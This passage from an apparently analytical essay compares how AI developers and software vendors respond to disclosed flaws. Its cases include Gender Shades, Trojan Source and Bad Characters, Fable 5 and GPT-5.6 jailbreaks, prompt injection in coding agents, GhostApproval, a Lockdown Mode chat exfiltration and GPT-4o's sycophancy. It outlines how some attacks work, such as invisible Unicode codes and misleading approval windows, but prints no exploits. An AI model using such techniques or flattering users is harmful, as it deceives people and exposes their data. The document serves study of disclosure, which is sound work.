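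In the table, the error gap is the difference between a service's highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Days to new version, from private notice | Days to new version, from publication | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 14 | 34.4% | 16.7% |
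| Microsoft | 189 | 137 | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 190 | 138 | 33.7% | 3.6% |
| Kairos (not named) | – | – | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | – | – | Not measured | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini give only the first set of days and don't say when they started counting. They must have started at the private notice on 19 December, because Microsoft announced its update on 26 June 2018, 189 days after that notice but only 137 days after publication. The software vendors in Project Zero's records took an average of 61 days from private notice, so IBM was about as fast as they were, and the other two companies took about three times as long.

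### Whether publicity caused the improvement

IBM responded the fastest, but its response is the weakest evidence that disclosure pressures companies to fix flaws. In February 2018 it told Buolamwini that it had been working on its new service for nine months, which means it started about seven months before it received the paper. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT that the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". The audit may have affected when IBM released the model and which results it published, but it can't have prompted the work.

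The other two cases are harder to interpret. Microsoft said in February that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, and Gebru had by then joined its research division, so the company may have had other ways to learn about the problem. But its June announcement referred to "recent concerns" about such services. Megvii had not replied to Buolamwini by early February, and on 27 June Fortune (2018) reported that the company still hadn't said publicly whether it would improve Face++. According to Raji and Buolamwini, Megvii released its new version that same day, one day after Microsoft. They suggest that naming several competitors at once pushes each to keep up with the others. Megvii could hardly have retrained a model in a day, but it could have timed its release to follow Microsoft's.

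The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had measured their services in 2017, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast these two companies were improving. But even IBM, which improved the least of the three named companies, cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have had to start at about 49%, which is no better than guessing, and Kairos at about 40%. Amazon therefore almost certainly improved less than the named companies, while Kairos could conceivably have improved as much as IBM.

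Even so, five companies are too few to rule out chance. The three named companies had the three smallest error gaps in August 2018. If naming had no effect and the three had been chosen at random from the five, they would still have had the smallest gaps one time in ten.

The companies also weren't chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose services partly for their market share and influence, and a market leader may have more staff to put on a problem. Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first study, and Amazon because of news that police were using its product. Both companies had therefore faced the issue in public, although newspapers had not reported their error rates. If naming made the difference, a company seems to respond more to a published figure about its own product than to news that the whole industry has a problem.

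The study can't separate the effects of publicity and private notice, because the three named companies got both and the other two got neither. Microsoft might have released the same update in June even if the paper had never come out. The software studies had a milder form of this problem, because they included vulnerabilities that stayed private.

### How much the companies had fixed

IBM reported a much larger improvement than the retest found. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a February 2018 news report in which IBM promised a nearly tenfold improvement for darker-skinned women. IBM had run its own version of the audit and got an error rate of 3.46% for this group, about a tenth of the original 34.7%. Raji and Buolamwini's retest found 16.97%, about half the original rate. The results differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its service had at least 99%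 confidence, while the audit counted every answer.

Microsoft said it had cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. In the retest, its error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14, from 20.8% to 1.5%, which is close enough to support the claim.

The companies may also have improved on this test more than they did in general. The researchers hadn't given them the photos, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Closing the gap in gender classification is therefore weak evidence that a company has closed gaps in other uses of the same technology. The NIST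 test covered most of the industry, though, so it doesn't show that these three companies' fixes were narrow.

### Why better data worked

The companies attributed much of the improvement to training data. IBM trained its new model on half a million images with a better balance of skin types and changed the underlying network. Microsoft expanded its training and test data, collected more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier.

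This works for faces because nobody is trying to defeat the fix. A model that has learned from enough photos of darker-skinned women will usually do well on new ones. But people who write jailbreaks respond to an update by looking for requests unlike any in the new training data.

The fix also made the product better for paying customers. Overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, whereas a fix for a jailbreak often blocks harmless requests. In the cost model, a fix that brings in extra business is worth making early even if the flaw is secret. If the fix in the earlier invented example earned the company $1,000 a day, the cheapest date to make it would be day 42 for a secret flaw and day 27 for a public one, compared with days 60 and 30 when the fix earns nothing. Publicity would then bring the fix forward by 15 days instead of 30. Part of what looks like a response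 to the audit may therefore have been ordinary product improvement.

Better data won't fix every bias either. Engineers can count the mistakes in gender classification because the correct labels are known. Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, called improving it mainly a technical challenge and thought biases that come from society were harder to deal with. A hiring model trained on the decisions of biased managers will learn to copy those decisions, and training it on more of them will make it copy them more accurately.

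Haste also harmed people outside the companies. To address the problem, IBM built a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people who uploaded the photographs had licensed them for reuse, but had no way of knowing that they would be used for facial recognition.

### Trojan Source and Bad Characters

The second case directly compares AI systems with ordinary software. Computers store text as a series of codes, some of which are invisible or change the order in which letters appear on screen. Nicholas Boucher and his colleagues at Cambridge found that they could use these codes to make text look normal to a person while a machine read something else. They first used this against language-processing systems, such as translators and filters for abusive comments, and called the attack Bad Characters. They then adapted it to source code and called that version Trojan Source. A programmer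 reviewing a file could approve code that looked harmless but did something different when it ran.

*Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) calls the Trojan Source disclosure a natural experiment, mainly because it allowed researchers to compare companies with nonprofits, and organisations that handle reports themselves with those that outsource the job. The paper also compares the response to Trojan Source with that of the language-processing companies. Boucher (2024) gives a later account of both in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*.

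The researchers sent the first Trojan Source reports on 25 July 2021 and announced the flaw publicly on 1 November in *Trojan Source*, a post on their laboratory's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. In those 99 days, they and CERT/CC notified nineteen companies and open-source organisations. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch.

| Type of software | Changed | Declined or made no commitment |
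|---|---|---|
| Websites that host code | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket | – |
| Code editors | Visual Studio Code, Emacs; partly Visual Studio and Sublime Text | – |
| Programming languages and compilers | Rust, GCC, Julia; partly LLVM | Java, Node.js, Go, C#; Python said it might act later |

Many of the fixes, including those for Rust and GitHub, appeared on the day of publication, and GCC's came later. Vendors usually hold a finished patch until an embargo ends, so the work may have taken less than 99 days. The dates suggest the vendors took the deadline seriously, and Boucher believes such a countdown makes companies repair software quickly.

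The language-processing companies did far less. The researchers reported the flaws to contacts at the companies whose models they had broken and proposed defences. More than two years later, Boucher found "virtually no changes", except that Google appeared to have updated Google Translate to withstand invisible characters and lookalike letters. It was still vulnerable to codes that reorder text.

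Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than systems programmers are, and people expect less reliability from language models. The press also paid much less attention to Bad Characters, and the technology and its market were new.

The cost of retraining can't explain much here, because the proposed defences didn't require it. A company could remove the suspicious codes before the text reached the model, or turn the text into an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the model received only what a person would see. In the researchers' test on a translation model, character recognition stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion codes, and most that used lookalike letters. It lowered the quality score for ordinary translations by about 6%, which might put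 a company off, but simple filtering would probably have lowered it less.

### How well the two sides match

The same researchers discovered both attacks, which work in nearly the same way and so allow an unusually close comparison between software and AI. Some companies appear on both sides of the comparison. Microsoft added warnings to Visual Studio Code, and its subsidiary GitHub did the same, but Boucher reports no change to Microsoft's translation service. Google, by contrast, partly fixed its translator but made no commitment for its programming language, Go. Responses evidently varied about as much between teams within one company as between the two industries.

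The researchers also disclosed the attacks in different ways. For Trojan Source, they set a publication date, brought in CERT/CC, obtained two CVE numbers, submitted reports to bounty programmes and launched a website that got more than 42,000 views in two days. For Bad Characters, they wrote to people they knew and didn't try the bounty programmes, because they assumed that machine-learning flaws would be out of scope. The software vendors therefore faced more pressure as well as a different kind of flaw. Boucher's results could mean that AI developers respond poorly to disclosure, or that they respond as software vendors do but were under less pressure.

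The two flaws also put different people at risk. Trojan Source threatened companies whose programmers might approve malicious code, and many of those companies were the vendors' customers. Bad Characters could hide abuse from a filter, which mostly hurts the people who then read it. Under the cost model, a vendor has more reason to fix Trojan Source quickly, even if the press treats the two flaws alike.

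The samples are also small. The language systems in the experiments came mainly from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. If those four were the companies notified, one of them made a change, while nine of nineteen software vendors promised a patch. If software and AI companies were equally likely to act, chance alone would produce a result at least this poor for the AI companies about 40% of the time. Counting promises to patch also makes the software vendors look better, because a promise is a looser measure than a change researchers can detect from outside.

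### What the two cases imply for the six premises

The first premise, that the company accepts the report as a flaw, did not always hold even for software. Oracle closed the Trojan Source report on Java as "Not a Bug". Outsourced bounty platforms quickly dismissed several reports because the attack was unfamiliar, and the researchers often made more progress when they asked for one of the vendor's own employees to look. They also noticed more interest once they could cite a CVE number. AI developers' reluctance to accept jailbreak reports may therefore be partly due to how new these flaws are, and could fade as the flaws become routine.

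Both cases give some support to the second premise, that publicity makes inaction more damaging to a company, though neither isolates the effect of publicity. Companies did more when reporters had printed their names beside their error rates, or when a well-publicised deadline was approaching.

On the third premise, the facial analysis case shows that developers can repair a biased model within about six months. Bad Characters shows that they may leave a flaw unfixed even when a remedy is available and requires fairly few resources. If that is typical, showing that a jailbreak is easy to block, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave try to do, won't be enough to make developers block it.

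Partial fixes, which the fourth premise rules out, were common among both AI developers and software vendors. IBM closed half of its error gap. Google Translate still had one of its original weaknesses, and GitHub warned about reordered text but not about lookalike letters. A software patch can leave part of a flaw open, and a change to a model can close one completely.

Outsiders could tell what had changed, as the fifth premise requires, only because the same researchers repeated their tests. IBM's announcement alone would have misled outsiders about the size of its improvement.

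The sixth premise concerns who learns about a flaw. The developers of the programming language Julia weren't among those warned about Trojan Source, but they fixed it after reading about it. Publication can therefore speed up a fix by informing people the researchers missed, without pressuring anyone. This effect should be larger for jailbreaks that work on many models.

### What a controlled comparison would require

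A proper experiment would randomly assign flaws to different disclosure terms. Researchers could collect new flaws in served models, measure each one before telling anybody, and then report them privately to the developers. Half the reports would give no publication date, and the other half would say that the researchers would publish in 45 days. Developers would otherwise get the same information at the same time, so any difference in how quickly they fixed the flaws would come from the threat of publication.

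The draw should happen within each developer, because there are too few large developers to compare groups of companies. Each report would have to state its terms clearly, or the developer might rush to fix every flaw in case it became public. The tester would also have to assign any jailbreak that works on several models to the same group for every developer, because publishing it for one model makes it public for the others.

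To limit the danger, the researchers could publish the developer's name, the type of flaw and the current attack success rate, but withhold the prompts. They could leave out weapons-related jailbreaks and include flaws such as bias and sycophancy.

A standard formula for survival studies gives a rough idea of the size needed. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of fixes the researchers must observe is

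fixes needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the hazard ratio. If publicity had the effect that Arora and colleagues estimated for software (h = 2.37), about 42 fixes would be enough. If it made a fix only one and a half times likelier on any given day, the researchers would need about 190. The true numbers would be higher, because one engineering team may fix several flaws at once.

A similar design could test the effect of naming developers publicly. Researchers would measure every developer's model, name a random half of the developers in a first report and the rest in a second report six months later, and retest all the models just before the second report. Gender Shades came close to this design by accident, but lacked the first measurement and the random selection.

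Collecting enough reports is possible, at least for code. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, gathered 6,427 bounty reports on open-source software to compare AI projects with others. But these reports cover bugs in programs rather than flaws in models, and the people who reported them chose the disclosure terms.

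## How developers responded to public flaws in 2025 and 2026

In the week that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, outsiders disclosed two supposed jailbreaks of it. A hacker posted one on social media, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a jailbreak. Amazon reported the other to the US government, and Anthropic withdrew the model about a day later. The two cases are worth comparing because they involved the same developer, model and safeguards, but the audience for the disclosure wasn't the only difference between them.

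### A public claim that Anthropic disputed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

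SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The service passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a user could mistake one model's answer for the other's. Anthropic also distinguished the model's own refusals, which people can often talk a model out of, from its classifiers, which run separately. It would consider a jailbreak real only if it bypassed the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said a review of recent use had found no sign of that.

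If this account is right, there was little to fix, but Anthropic was judging its own product and used a narrow definition of a jailbreak. A model that stops refusing under pressure is still behaving in a way its developer didn't intend, even if its answers are harmless. Anthropic responded to the publicity with a detailed answer within days, but announced no change to the model.

### Amazon's report

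On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's call was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. She also cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

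Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, the company said it had seen the technique identify a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It argued that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, they would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models.

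Anthropic later reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could produce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

### The government's account

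David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

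Other officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed its "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details.

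These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Nobody could have retrained and tested a classifier within the 90-minute deadline, since even the security company Sangfor's fast procedure takes about 16 hours. Anthropic could therefore comply only by withdrawing the model. It argued instead that the bypass was narrow, which officials could reasonably have taken as a refusal.

The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business reported that it gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities unique to that model. The available evidence favours Anthropic, since much weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

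The government may still have had grounds for caution. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from abilities at that level, so even a small gap in them could have been a sign of larger ones. According to Nolan's summary of a Semafor report, the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

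### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic says that the reported technique gets past the new classifier in under 1% of cases, and that the resulting answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Attackers could use the flaw for only about a day after Amazon's call, because the model then went offline. Customers went without the product for 19 days. With a software vulnerability, customers usually keep using the product and remain at risk until a patch arrives.

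The order also changed what delay cost Anthropic. In the invented example of the $3.6 million patch, a public flaw costs the company $4,000 a day and the cheapest date for a fix is day 30. If the product were off the market and the company lost $100,000 a day until it had a fix, the cheapest date would be day 6. A fix that blocked harmless requests at a cost of $2,000 a day would still be cheapest at about day 6, whereas with the product on sale the cheapest date would move to day 42. This could explain why Anthropic accepted a classifier that it knew would annoy programmers. Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction in Fable 5.1.

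The government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" (quoted in Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman). Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test each new safeguard, so the government should now hear of serious flaws even when the finder tells only the company.

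### Publication, severity or state power?

Publication did little to prompt the fix. The hacker's claim was public from the start and Anthropic rebutted it, while Amazon's report became news only because the government acted on it. But the two cases aren't fully comparable, because Amazon's researchers are more credible than an anonymous hacker with screenshots, and Anthropic accepted that they had got past a classifier. Anthropic might eventually have fixed what they found without a government order, but it probably wouldn't have hurried, because it considered the behaviour borderline and later chose to allow much of it.

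Anthropic's judgment of the flaw's severity can't explain the response either. Under the scale the company drafted afterwards, a jailbreak belongs in the lowest class if it gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools. Officials may have stepped in because of how severe they judged the flaw to be.

That leaves the government's order as the most direct cause. The laws that Temizkan and colleagues linked to faster software patches apply to many vendors, who can plan for them, whereas this order named one company and gave it a few hours. Politics may also have played a part. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Fox Business reported that officials had told the company its release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

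One person told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. If so, the threat of an order would be enough to make them comply in future. But Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as warning that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects to lose its product over a narrow jailbreak has a reason to keep such findings quiet.

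### A more serious jailbreak that drew no order

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds and reported jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to block. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, including some that worked for developing exploits.

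By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks in the institute's reports, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model completed 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when the safeguards' blocking was off, 10% when it was on, and 0% after further changes. OpenAI had apparently blocked that technique, but the institute's experts still found other jailbreaks in every round of testing.

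Something similar had happened with GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI made several updates in response to the institute's universal jailbreak, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

*Policy Pulse* called the GPT-5.6 finding arguably worse than Amazon's, because the jailbreaks were universal and went well beyond identifying vulnerabilities. Yet the White House approved the model's wider release on 8 July. Severity alone therefore can't explain why the government forced one model offline and allowed the other's release.

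The institute's testers had advantages an attacker would lack. As they worked, OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the safety monitor's reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI had also dealt with the reported jailbreaks before the public could use the model. It had agreed to a government request to limit the model to vetted partners from 26 June, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal", as Sobhan reports.

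A delayed launch pressures a developer much as a disclosure deadline does. OpenAI earned little from GPT-5.6 until the wider release, so it had good reason to finish its fixes by then. It also knew that the system card would mention the institute's results. But OpenAI writes its own system cards, so it controlled the wording and amount of detail. The card gives no dates for individual reports or fixes.

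### Flaws in the products around the models

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI coding tool or agent almost every day. Many of the flaws involved prompt injection, and he had reported them privately beforehand.

Response times varied a lot. Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Code on 6 June, 11 days after his report and two months before he published. Microsoft took 44 days to patch a flaw in GitHub Copilot that could have let an attacker run code on a programmer's machine, and released the patch on 12 August, the day his post appeared. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged his report of 1 April but hadn't confirmed a fix when he went public more than 120 days later.

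In 2026, the security company Wiz got similarly varied responses to a flaw it named GhostApproval, which affected six coding assistants. A malicious project could make an assistant's approval window misleading, so that users who thought they were approving a harmless change let the assistant write files elsewhere on the computer. *Policy Pulse* lists each company's response as of July.

- Amazon and Cursor had released fixed versions with CVE numbers.
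- Google had fixed its assistant, Antigravity, and was waiting for a CVE number.
- Augment and Windsurf were still working on it.
- Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability.

Wiz's report reached Anthropic nine days after Anthropic added its own warning to Claude Code in February, so Wiz must have sent it in February or early March. If Wiz told the others at about the same time, Augment and Windsurf had at least four months' notice, nearly three times CERT/CC's usual embargo.

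In a more recent case, researchers found that crafted content in a preview window could bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting meant to prevent data leaks, and send a user's chats to an attacker. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, dated 6 November, reports that an attacker could have obtained the entire chat history. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes the flaw as already patched, so OpenAI had fixed it by the time the public heard of it, as a software vendor normally would.

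### Flattery, sexualised images and advice to teenagers

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it, and they posted examples over the weekend. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users in a trial seemed to like the update. The private warning hadn't stopped the release, but public complaints got the update reversed within three days. This is about the strongest evidence available that publicity works. However, the complaints showed OpenAI how widespread the problem was, which a few testers couldn't do. The fix was also unusually easy, because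 the old version was ready to use and the people complaining were OpenAI's own customers.

The flaw in Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, mostly harmed people who weren't its customers. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using it to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January, SpaceXAI limited image requests on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, the company said it would stop everyone on X from using Grok to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes.

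Reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get it to make some images of this kind. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon were suing over sexualised images of children that Grok had made, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

Three months before the scandal, in October 2025, the same company had sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon. A chemical weapon could do far more harm than a doctored photograph, but the photographs were public, the victims could complain, and regulators were asking questions. The comparison supports the idea that outside pressure matters, but it isn't conclusive, because restricting an image feature is simpler than blocking a universal jailbreak, and the company may have worked on the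 jailbreak without telling anyone.

ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers has been under scrutiny for longer. On 8 October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). On 31 October OpenAI announced tighter limits on practical weapons information for under-18s and promised a safety report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The announcement came only 23 days after the criticism, but OpenAI may have been responding to something else, since the announcement also dealt with information on past mass attacks.

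The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, then published its own test of ChatGPT using simulated children. It judged 41% of the answers harmful, and 82% when testers used simple ways to get around the safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT almost never alerted parents to a child in crisis, although OpenAI had promised it would. The group wants stricter rules and grades the answers itself, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The missing alerts are easier to verify and are clearly a flaw. Oregon sued OpenAI in the week before the report came out, and Newsroom America relays the group's claim that its earlier research is helping the state's case. Publicity can therefore add to the pressure on a developer through the courts, though slowly.

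### The cases side by side

The table adds the Inception jailbreak, which CERT/CC handled in 2025.

| Case | Private notice | Publication | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception jailbreak, eight chatbots | From 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Unspecified changes by various companies | A claim in December 2026 that it worked on Claude again |
| GPT-4o flattery | Testers' doubts before release | From 25 April 2025 | Prompt edit on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Milder flattery |
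| Claude Code data leak | 26 May 2025 | August 2025 | Fix on 6 June 2025 | Risk of other prompt injections |
| GitHub Copilot code execution | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Patch on 12 August 2025 | Risk of other prompt injections |
| Devin prompt injections | 1 April 2025 | August 2025 | No confirmed fix by publication | The reported flaws |
| SpaceXAI universal jailbreak | October 2025 | August 2026 | Automated reply | No known fix |
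| Grok's sexualised images | None known | Early January 2026 | Limits on 9 and 14 January | Some images, and lawsuits |
| GhostApproval, six assistants | By early March 2026 | July 2026 | Fixes from Amazon, Cursor and Google | Two unfinished fixes and one dispute |
| Fable 5, hacker's claim | None known | June 2026 | Rebuttal | Refusals that users can talk the model out of |
| Fable 5, Amazon's report | 11 June 2026, to the government | 12 June 2026 | Withdrawal on 12 June, new classifier by 1 July | Under 1% of attempts, and more false refusals |
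| GPT-5.6 Sol universal jailbreaks | Before launch | 9 July 2026 | Work to block each reported jailbreak by launch | Similar jailbreaks |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | None known | 8 October 2026 | New weapons limits on 31 October, perhaps unrelated | 41% harmful answers in a November test |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Before November 2026 | Early November 2026 | Patch before publication | Nothing known |

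Developers handled flaws in the software around a model most like conventional software flaws. The finders reported them privately, most of the companies fixed them before publication, and several fixes came with a version number or a CVE number. Particular companies were slow to respond. GhostApproval was much the same flaw in all six assistants, so the difficulty of fixing it can't explain why Amazon finished and Augment didn't.

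Developers mostly responded to jailbreak reports by blocking the reported technique without fixing the wider class of jailbreaks. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 under close government attention, and Anthropic did it for Fable 5 under an export order. More pressure evidently led to a faster fix for the reported technique, but there is little sign that it led to a fix for the wider class.

When the flaw was in a model's general behaviour, the outcome depended on whether the developer could easily return to an earlier version. OpenAI could undo a three-day-old update to GPT-4o, but it had no earlier version of ChatGPT that was known to be safe for teenagers.

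Who put pressure on developers seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of flaw. Researchers who set a publication date got most software teams to act. Users got developers to act when they disliked the behaviour themselves. When a flaw harmed outsiders, as with Grok's images and the cybersecurity jailbreaks, developers responded most clearly after governments became involved. The cost model predicts this, since a developer bears little of an outsider's loss unless someone forces it to.

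The kind of flaw and the source of pressure tend to go together in these cases. Researchers set deadlines mainly for software flaws, and governments intervened mainly over jailbreaks and illegal images. For example, nobody gave a developer a 45-day deadline to fix a bias, and no government ordered Cognition to repair Devin. We therefore can't separate the effects of the two on developers' responses using these thirteen cases, and more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't help much.

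### Reports that never become cases

The table also probably overstates how responsive developers are, because news outlets around the world cover a model's withdrawal but usually don't report an unanswered email. The public knows about the October 2025 report to SpaceXAI only because the person who sent it wrote an article about disclosure ten months later. Most people who get an automated reply presumably give up.

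Developers could look much more responsive than they are if their fixes become public more often than the reports they ignore. Suppose researchers send 100 serious reports, and developers fix 30 of the flaws promptly and ignore the other 70. If half of the fixes become public but only a tenth of the ignored reports do, people will hear of 15 fixes and 7 ignored reports. Developers will appear to have acted on about 68% of reports, when they acted on 30%.

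Coordinated disclosure adds to the distortion, because many researchers wait for a fix before they publish. Non-disclosure agreements, such as those in the weapons bounties, hide both fixes and failures. The information that becomes public is often the developer's own summary. For example, four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many findings there were or how long each one took to resolve.

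Some news coverage is biased the other way, toward understating fixes, because watchdogs publish failures and seldom report later that a developer has fixed them. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), its investigators got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day. By the time the results came out in November, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, so readers couldn't tell whether the same requests would still have worked.

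The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how big either is. A fair sample would include every report researchers sent, even those that got no answer, and follow each for the same length of time. Google's Project Zero does this for the software vulnerabilities it finds.
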